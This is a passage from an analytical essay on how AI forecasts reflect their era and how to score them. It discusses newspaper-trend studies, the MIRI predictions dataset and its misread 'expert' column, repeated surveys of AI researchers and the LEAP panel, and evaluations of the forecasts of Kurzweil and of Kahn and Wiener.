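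They also held a workshop where engineers discussed an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had hired some of the best researchers in the field and now had to choose what to sell. The engineers were asked which products were feasible, how the company might market them and how the products would affect society. Asking what a company should sell encourages answers about customers. The products in the article include a typewriter that takes dictation, a machine that takes orders from shoppers, a robot tutor and a player of chess, bridge and Monopoly.

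| Product | Expected prototype |
|---|---|
| System that identifies people by voice, face or fingerprint | Late 1970s |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 |
| Factory robot with eye-hand coordination | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s |
| Typewriter for normal speech | Mid-1980s |

These dates are for prototypes and RAND's are for widespread use, so one can't compare them directly. Still, diagnosis, teaching machines and robots appear on both lists, and the lists differ mainly in where people would use them. The managers in RAND's forecast plan the economy, while the machines in the 1973 forecast work in shops, offices and clinics. The forecasts are only nine years apart and both groups consulted technical experts, so the difference probably comes more from who asked, and what they asked for, than from any change in the times.

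The fears had become more specific. Firschein and colleagues worried about particular workers, such as secretaries, and about governments using automatic identification to monitor people. They thought companionship from machines might reduce contact between people. They also noted that some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure someone, and proposed a review board like those in medicine. Most of these concerns could appear in a report from 2026. The exception is their worry that automatic diagnosis might add to population pressure by lengthening lives. Population pressure was a common concern in the years after Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968).

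### Three decades of newspaper coverage

One list can't show whether a concern was growing or fading. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tracked hopes and concerns about AI in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. They searched more than three million articles for "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that contained each hope or concern.

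Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Within that steady balance, the subjects changed:

- The fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s. Concern that AI lacks ethics also grew.
- The fear that AI would take jobs rose sharply in the last years of the study, while the hope that it would make work easier or unnecessary became less common.
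- Hopes for health care and education increased.
- Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, as investment in the field collapsed, and then declined.

The topics associated with AI changed too. In the late 1980s they included space weapons, because President Reagan's missile-defence plan needed computers to control it. Chess appeared in the late 1990s, search engines a decade later and driverless vehicles after 2010.

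The figures for rare concerns are uncertain. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if any one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but lost 41% of the real cases. These errors matter for the concern about loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so the trend is probably not just an effect of how the workers marked the newspaper.

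A more basic limit is that Fast and Horvitz chose the categories in 2016, drawing partly on a 2008–09 study of AI's long-term future that Horvitz had co-chaired. A fear that had died out by 2016, or had not yet become prominent, could show up in the results only if it happened to fit a category. No category covers surveillance, for instance, or the electricity that computers use. The study therefore measures how the priorities of 2016 developed, which is not quite the same as finding the priorities of 1986.

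Searching old newspapers for a modern term is also likely to make a concern seem newer than it is. Fast and Horvitz extended the study back to 1956 using short summaries of articles, and the first worry they found about AI and jobs dates from the early 1980s. RAND's experts were already discussing that fear in 1964, but they used the word "automation".

People living at the same time can also disagree about what to fear. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps, all published between 2022 and 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could wipe out humanity and wants governments to be able to halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees the danger in stagnation and regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and defends their right to refuse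 harmful systems. The sample is too small to show how popular these views were, but it does show that readers need to know a forecast's camp as well as its date to understand its priorities.

### Forecasts that attract money

Forecasts can also influence priorities, as researchers in the sociology of expectations have argued since the 1990s. Their main idea, as Barkett (2026) summarizes it in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is that a promise about a technology attracts investment, skilled people and public acceptance, which make the promise more likely to come true. Governments can also commit themselves this way. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of the national AI plans of China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that past investment creates pressure for returns and promises create pressure to fulfil them.

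One of RAND's panellists raised a version of this problem in the 1960s, objecting that experts might answer strategically if they thought a published forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer replied with a small piece of mathematics. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that something will happen if a forecaster announces that its probability is *x*. If announcements have no effect, *f*(*x*) is the same whatever the forecaster says. If they attract money, *f*(*x*) rises with *x*. An honest forecaster then needs a value that remains correct once it is public:

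*f*(*x*) = *x*

Suppose that announcing a probability *x* makes the event's actual probability *f*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.5*x*. If the forecaster announces 30%, the probability rises to 45%, so the forecast is too low. If the forecaster announces 60%, the probability becomes 60%. Herbert Simon published a similar solution for election forecasts in 1954. Such solutions show that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate. However, when *f* rises steeply over part of its range, several values may satisfy *f*(*x*) = *x*, so two forecasters could announce different probabilities and each would be right if the public believed that one.

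Gordon and Helmer firmly rejected the idea that publishing their results might change history. Three years later, in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) came closer to the panellist's view. He wrote that the main purpose of long-range forecasts was to inform decision-makers, who could then make better futures more likely.

RAND's space panel shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on funding. Its members agreed closely about the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that these specialists expected to keep. Their median date for a crewed Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and astronauts landed in 1969. The panel was in effect reporting a schedule that already had a budget. It also expected a permanent Moon base by 1984 and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Here it assumed that the money would keep coming, but no government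 paid for these projects.

Funding does not always make a forecast come true. It can pay for what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, but it can't guarantee that anyone will have the missing insight. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build logic-based computers. The American and British governments started large computing programmes the next year, partly in response. The Japanese forecast attracted funding even in rival countries, as the sociology of expectations would predict, yet the project achieved little of what it had promised.

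### Essays by the heads of AI companies

Barkett applies these ideas to two essays from the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* in September, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

1. The author keeps a distance from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei explains a wish not to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, then suggests that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten.
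2. AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman places it after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age.
3. The author admits that there are risks, but the admission barely affects the conclusion.
4. The company seems essential to the future in question, although the author hardly mentions it.

A reader who asks what's missing would notice the fourth move. Barkett notes that neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, all of which affect what the companies build and when.

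Barkett argues that because the two rivals had good reasons to sound different, the resemblance must come at least partly from their position as heads of leading AI companies. This is plausible but hard to establish from two essays, and Barkett accepts that imitation or market pressure may explain some of the resemblance. The comparison also covers only people who run companies. Herbert Simon, a university professor, gave a talk in 1957 that was just as sweeping. If academics regularly write this way, the moves may come from enthusiasm for one's own work as much as from running a company.

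### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

Barkett deliberately leaves aside whether the predictions are accurate, and rightly so, because the analysis could not settle it. Someone who profits from a forecast can still be right, but a motive affects how strongly the forecaster's word supports the forecast, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be doing most office work within ten years. A researcher with nothing to gain would predict this 80% of the time if it were going to happen, and 20% of the time if it weren't. If that researcher predicts it, the reader should raise the estimate to 63%. Now suppose a company head would predict it 95% of the time if it were going to happen, and 90% of the time if it weren't, because the prediction attracts investors either way. This prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 31%.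 The company head's motive makes the prediction very weak evidence, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that AI must be further away.

This applies only to claims supported by nothing but the forecaster's word. Amodei also gives reasons why progress in biology might be slower than AI's intelligence alone would allow, such as the time that physical processes take and the shortage of good data, and a biologist can check these without knowing who wrote them. People with a stake in a forecast are often well informed, too. RAND's space specialists knew the launch schedule, and the AI researchers whom Firschein and colleagues consulted knew which prototypes already worked. Still, whether the heads of AI companies have forecast well can only be judged from their record.

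Helmer's 1967 paper contains forecasts of both kinds. He had helped develop the Delphi method and had an obvious interest in its future. He predicted that specialists around the world would sit at consoles linked to a central computer and reach a consensus through it, and he called Delphi a "primitive precursor" of that process. Online forecasting platforms now do something similar, though without one central computer. He also thought it "virtually certain" that the Moon would have a permanent colony by 2000. The prediction about Delphi was the better of the two, even though Helmer had more to gain from it.

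## Testing the pattern across many forecasts

A 1967 forecast of a Moon colony and a hand crank drawn in about 1899 both fit the idea that forecasts follow their era. But anyone who already believes the idea can easily find such cases, and has little reason to look for ones that don't fit. Alfred Marshall's learning machine, which hardly anyone had heard of before 1994, fits badly. A single example also provides no comparison. If a researcher in 1970 expected human-level AI in 15 years, the optimism of the time may explain the estimate, but only if researchers in more pessimistic years gave longer ones.

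In a collection of dated forecasts, we can measure each forecast's distance, which is the number of years between when it was made and the year it named. If forecasters follow the mood of their time, distances should be short in boom years and long in slumps. If they follow a habit, distances should stay the same. If they all have one calendar year in mind and learn nothing new, distances should shrink by one year each year. Such collections test little besides the dates, since they seldom record the mechanism or the setting.

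### The MIRI dataset

The best-known collection belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, and 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year before he and Sotala analysed them. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if a forecaster named one. Some of this was guesswork, because "within thirty years" can be a range or a deadline.

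The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert", making this the most common range. A cynic would say that forecasters prefer it because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figures weak evidence for such a preference.

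They found no support for a related theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have landed in that window by chance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If the law held, young forecasters would predict a much longer wait than old ones, so the correlation would be strongly negative.

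The forecasters may not have been predicting the same thing. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, noted that "human-level AI" sometimes meant a near-perfect copy of a person and sometimes software that could do a worker's job more cheaply. Only some people required it to be conscious.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, rested on a mistake. It had suggested that expertise was no help in predicting AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet did have a column for the method behind each prediction, and that one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry.

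The label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, along with non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong counted again by occupation:

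| Forecasters | Predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ. Armstrong thought all of them except "others" still favoured forecasts of 10 to 25 years, but the preference is twice as strong among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers. That may be a selection effect, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom choose to work on it. The percentages also come from very few people. In AI Impacts' version of the data, futurists made only six of the forecasts since 2000.

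### Early forecasts and late ones

Before comparing periods, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and repeat forecasts made by the same person within ten years. These removals, along with a few additions, reduced the dataset from 95 forecasts to 65.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI, so a straight-line trend accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that number. Forecasts from before and after 2000 also had similar distributions. Both results look more like a habit of predicting AI a similar number of years away than like changing moods. But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the collection, so they provide little evidence of how the 1960s differed from the 2000s.

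The dataset has only six predictions from before 1980, but all six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This calculation assumes the predictions were independent, but early AI researchers formed a small community and heard one another's guesses. It also assumes that nobody chose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing where the short predictions stopped.

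The other evidence from the period suggests the opposite. In a survey published in 1973, the British researcher Donald Michie asked 63 people when they expected human-level AI, and the median answer was 50 years. Of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared, only two had a longer median, and modern ones commonly gave 20 to 40 years. Michie's form seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected 30 had to pick one of those. Even so, his respondents don't seem to have been much more optimistic than their successors, and they outnumber the early statements in the dataset ten to one.

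The two results are compatible if the people who volunteered forecasts differed from the people who answered surveys. AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade further off, though the difference varied a good deal. People with exciting views are more likely to announce them, and journalists are more likely to print them. The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were all announcements of this kind, so they may be better evidence of what the boldest researchers thought, or were willing to say, than of what the field thought.

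### Why failed predictions tend to be short

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread of distances as the whole collection, and they concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample. An invented example shows why. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that there is still no AI by the end of 2015.

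| Year of forecast | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Nobody's forecasting habits changed, and a third of all the forecasts were for ten years ahead. Yet half of the six failures are ten-year forecasts, and only one is a thirty-year forecast. Because short forecasts can fail sooner, a list of failed predictions will make past forecasters look more impatient than they were, even if the person compiling it is fair.

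In the MIRI dataset, the failed forecasts had about the same time horizons as the rest. If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have had shorter horizons, so the match suggests that habits changed and that newer forecasts included fewer long-range ones. Armstrong and Sotala inferred the opposite, but 15 failed forecasts are too few to support either conclusion firmly.

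### When the distance never shrinks

The joke that AI is always twenty years away implies that forecasters aren't paying attention. But a forecaster can reason correctly and still give the same distance every year. Suppose that in each year that begins without human-level AI, the chance of its arriving that year is *p*. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the median is the point at which this falls to one half:

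*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

If the annual chance of AI arriving, *p*, is 2.5%, then the median wait, *n*, is 27.4 years. The formula doesn't include the calendar year, so someone using it in 1970 would forecast 1997, and someone using it in 1990 would forecast 2017. Both could be right that *p* is 2.5%. The chance of fifty years passing without AI would be 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%, so it would be unlucky but not strange for the forecast date to keep moving later for half a century.

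The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, no matter how many decades of research have come before. This strong assumption suits a field waiting for an insight better than one making steady progress, where the remaining distance should shrink.

It also requires the forecaster to be certain of the 2.5%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. The median starts out about 28 years away. After thirty years without AI, the lower figure is more than three times as plausible as the higher one, and the median should be about 48 years away. If it were still 28 years away, the forecaster would need a reason, such as encouraging progress in the meantime.

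A constant distance is some evidence that forecasters are ignoring events around them, but AI Impacts is right that this evidence is weaker than it seems. To tell whether they are, one would have to ask them what they had expected to see by now.

### Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a forecast, and researchers can measure change by asking the same questions again. Grace has run one survey of AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey from 2019. All these surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 round also went to people who had recently published in a leading journal.

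| Year | Forecasters in sample | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

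These figures don't fit the joke. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast stayed at almost the same calendar year, so the predicted wait shrank nearly as fast as time passed. Then the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

Other respondents to the surveys were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answers were 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, each more than sixty years later than the answer about tasks, even though jobs are made up of tasks and the answers should be similar. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for occupations moved 28 years later. Someone could therefore support the claim that researchers became more optimistic in those years, or the claim that they became less so, by choosing which question to cite.

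The form of the question matters too. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the year by which they would give AI a 50% chance, and half gave the chance of AI by certain fixed years. For tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The method of analysis also affects the result. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the 2023 answers to both questions, used the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and got 2073 for tasks instead of the published 2047. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The respondents also disagreed widely. In the combined analysis, the middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

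The 13-year move is probably still meaningful, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording and arithmetic, and a bias that stays the same can't produce a change. The 2023 survey invited authors from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old. The 48-year move for occupations deserves more caution. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, the chance reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but not 80% until 2843. On a curve that flat, a change of a few percentage points can move the 50% date by decades.

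Respondents might also differ from the researchers who ignored the invitation. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) gives the 2023 response rate as 15%. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and most respondents were paid. People who took their first degree in Asia answered less often than average and expected AI sooner, which would make the published date slightly too late. Grace also wrote in October 2025 that results from a fourth round, held in 2024, were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026.

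It is better to take such figures from the survey papers themselves. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly drafted by language models, gives the right dates but says the gap between tasks and occupations arises because the question about occupations requires economic deployment. That contradicts the survey's instruction to respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

### The panel of 2026

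A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly questions the same AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

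The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held exactly the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Assuming arrival before 2100, the same expert would give a 75% chance by 2065, so the year with an even chance overall would be around 2057.

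The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, since the question asked when more than half of the panellists would *agree* that AGI existed. An earlier question of this kind led to a dispute in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Critics pointed out that predicting what a panel will say differs from giving the probability of an event, and the institute reworded its report of the result.

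The gap between the experts' 2050 and the 2047 of the 2023 survey therefore doesn't show that experts had become more cautious. The two surveys asked different people about different machines, and only one set aside the possibility that AI never comes. LEAP is better for comparing its own members' answers over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership can't explain these increases, but they are small, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

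### Do forecasts move when new systems appear?

The researchers' forecasts changed most between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release. The 2022 survey closed in August, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the next survey opened in October 2023. But in the same period, two widely signed open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Surveys more than a year apart can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of the public discussion around it.

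Other new systems had no such effect. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the first of Grace's surveys opened less than two months later. That survey's forecast was 2061, much later than the 2040 that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had obtained in 2012 and 2013, before most of the decade's successes with neural networks. Part of the difference must come from the choice of respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of Müller and Bostrom's paper, gives a median of 2040 for people at an AGI conference but 2050 for a group of leading AI researchers. Still, these dates show no sign of enthusiasm over AlphaGo's win.

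Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, a new kind of neural network called the transformer greatly improved how computers handled language. Respondents in 2019 expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than respondents in 2016 had expected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer may be the reason. Yet the forecast for human-level AI hardly moved, and among 49 people who answered in both years it went from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be chance in so small a group. Researchers seem to have revised the forecast that the new evidence bore on most directly, since general excitement should have made both dates earlier.

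The task forecasts of 2023 are mixed as well. Compared with 2022, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved to later dates. Habit could produce that result without any pessimism, because someone who always thinks a task is five years off will name 2021 in 2016 and 2028 in 2023.

Even a perfect match between forecasts and new systems wouldn't show that forecasters were following fashion, because a new system is also evidence, and sensible people change their forecasts when evidence arrives. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, and people who discover such an error ought to move their dates. LEAP's members had a similar surprise while the 2026 survey was still open. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete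 80% of the time to increase from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within that range.

Comparing answers given closer together helps narrow down why forecasts changed. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so one can compare answers given before and after the announcement, only weeks apart. But the people who answered late may differ from those who answered early, and ruling that out would require the same people to answer twice.

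Forecasters can make the comparison easier by saying what changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for fully automated AI research to 2027 and named the METR estimate that led them to do so. If METR later revises that estimate, readers can check whether the forecasters move their date back.

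## Scoring an old forecast without hindsight

Anyone who scores a forecast after its date has passed already knows how things turned out, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that people could have foreseen it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and telling different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending thought it had been more likely than people who were told none, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Armstrong and colleagues, who cite his work, add that people also falsely remember having predicted what happened.

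Someone scoring AI forecasts can go wrong in either direction. A vague old sentence about machines that converse starts to look like a forecast of ChatGPT, and a sensible forecast that failed starts to look foolish. Five rules reduce the damage:

1. Split the forecast into single claims that can come true or fail separately. Otherwise one striking sentence can earn credit for a whole paragraph.
2. Before looking up any outcomes, write down what would make each claim true, in which country, and what words like "common" mean. People who settle this afterwards tend to pick the meaning that fits.
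3. Set the margin on dates at the same stage, because it is tempting to forgive three years' lateness in a forecast one admires and not in one from a rival.
4. Give the claims in random order to several raters who can't see one another's answers. They all know the outcome, but their disagreements show which claims are too vague to score.
5. Score a simple rival forecast on the same claims, such as "nothing changes" or "the present trend continues". If the rival gets a claim right too, the forecaster needed no special foresight.

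None of this makes raters forget what happened. A further check is to give some raters a claim and others its opposite. If 60% of the first group agree with the claim and 55% of the second agree with the opposite, some raters are accepting whichever version they read.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong applied most of these rules to Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and published the first results in a blog post, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to rate them, and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated between 10 and 172 of them, for a total of 531 assessments. A statement counted as true if it was true by 2011.

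Under the instructions, raters had to judge whether a person in 1999 could have used the statement to plan ahead, rather than whether it looked impressive afterwards. They were also not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. The instructions included an invented example, the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall." After September 2001 it seems to refer only to the World Trade Center, but before then it might have meant two failing institutions or a Tolkien film.

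In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

| Rating | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Of the assessments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42% were true or weakly true. Earlier reviews that he commissioned had put the number of correct predictions at 102 out of 108 (94%) in one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another.

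Part of the gap may come from how people count statements. A reader of the blog post imagined four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first fails, Kurzweil might count one miss where Armstrong would count four. Splitting a prediction into parts can also produce easy hits. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, and later wondered why the second half had earned a point. Another reader noted that many of the statements depend on faster computers and would tend to be right or wrong together, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests.

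But counting can hardly explain a gap of more than forty points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil uses feedback poorly, and that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgment.

The choice of raters also mattered. A second group, of volunteers from the site Youtopia, judged only 30% of the same forecasts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to rate and did not work blind, so their result is less reliable, but twelve points is a large difference between two groups with nearly the same instructions.

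Armstrong's scoring had no baseline. The 2014 paper calls 42% impressive because the statements were often quite specific, such as one about harvesting the internet's idle computing power to match the hardware capacity of a human brain. It made that judgment in hindsight, as it partly admits. One reader of the blog post had read the book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins which forecasts seemed right. If that copy still exists, those marks would be a true baseline from 1999.

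The forecasts for 2019 did much worse. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, points out that false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. All 34 raters gave the same rating to only five statements, and they rated all five false. Two other statements, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were false in 2019 but true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Allowing a margin of one year would have counted both as correct for a reason unrelated to Kurzweil's argument. Armstrong had told the raters to ignore the pandemic.

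A reader who skimmed the 2019 list in 2020 thought Kurzweil had been much better on software than on hardware. Computer chips were still made of silicon rather than carbon nanotubes, but speech recognition and translation apps had recently become good enough for ordinary conversation. Kurzweil had also written that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks are widely used, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, never became nearly as important. Applying Armstrong's first rule would probably mean scoring the two separately.

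Some people defend Kurzweil as right but early. This defence has two testable versions. If he is always ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2029. If progress runs at half the speed he expected, what he forecast for twenty years will take forty, and most of them should be true by 2039.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each one as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate.

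The scale mixes up whether a prediction came true with how remarkable it was. "Bingo" was for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, so raters had to decide how remarkable it would have seemed in 1967, and hindsight distorts that judgment most. The panel agreed best on plainly worded items, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers. It agreed least on items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which were almost certain to come true.

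Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field, including health, defence, materials and aerospace. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could follow the trend.

Being influenced by its era does not necessarily make a forecast worse. Kahn and Wiener were extending what they could already see in the 1960s when they predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere, one of the four best-rated forecasts. They did the same in one of the four worst, which predicted the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The American government was testing this at the time. The cost of computing kept falling for decades, but nuclear digging never became acceptable.

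Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their list of a hundred innovations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean several things. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. If that range went up to odds of five to one, or 83%, everything on the first list should have been likelier than that, and at least 83 of the hundred should have come true. About 45 did, so on this reading they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser admits that he may be misreading the book, since Kahn and Wiener elsewhere deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He also notes that there is no baseline here either, such as a poll of other experts from 1967.

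The futurist Andy Hines found Albright's figure surprisingly low, since he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts. He went through the hundred innovations himself and concluded that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses would raise the score from about half to about three-quarters. His check was not fully independent, because he had read Albright's result first.

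### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People who collect old forecasts usually start with forecasters famous for being right or wrong. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He had the consultancy Arb Research score only their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that work, and rated each prediction for accuracy and difficulty. The easiest predictions stated what was already generally known, and the hardest had no trend to build on. The table covers forecasts made at least thirty years ahead.

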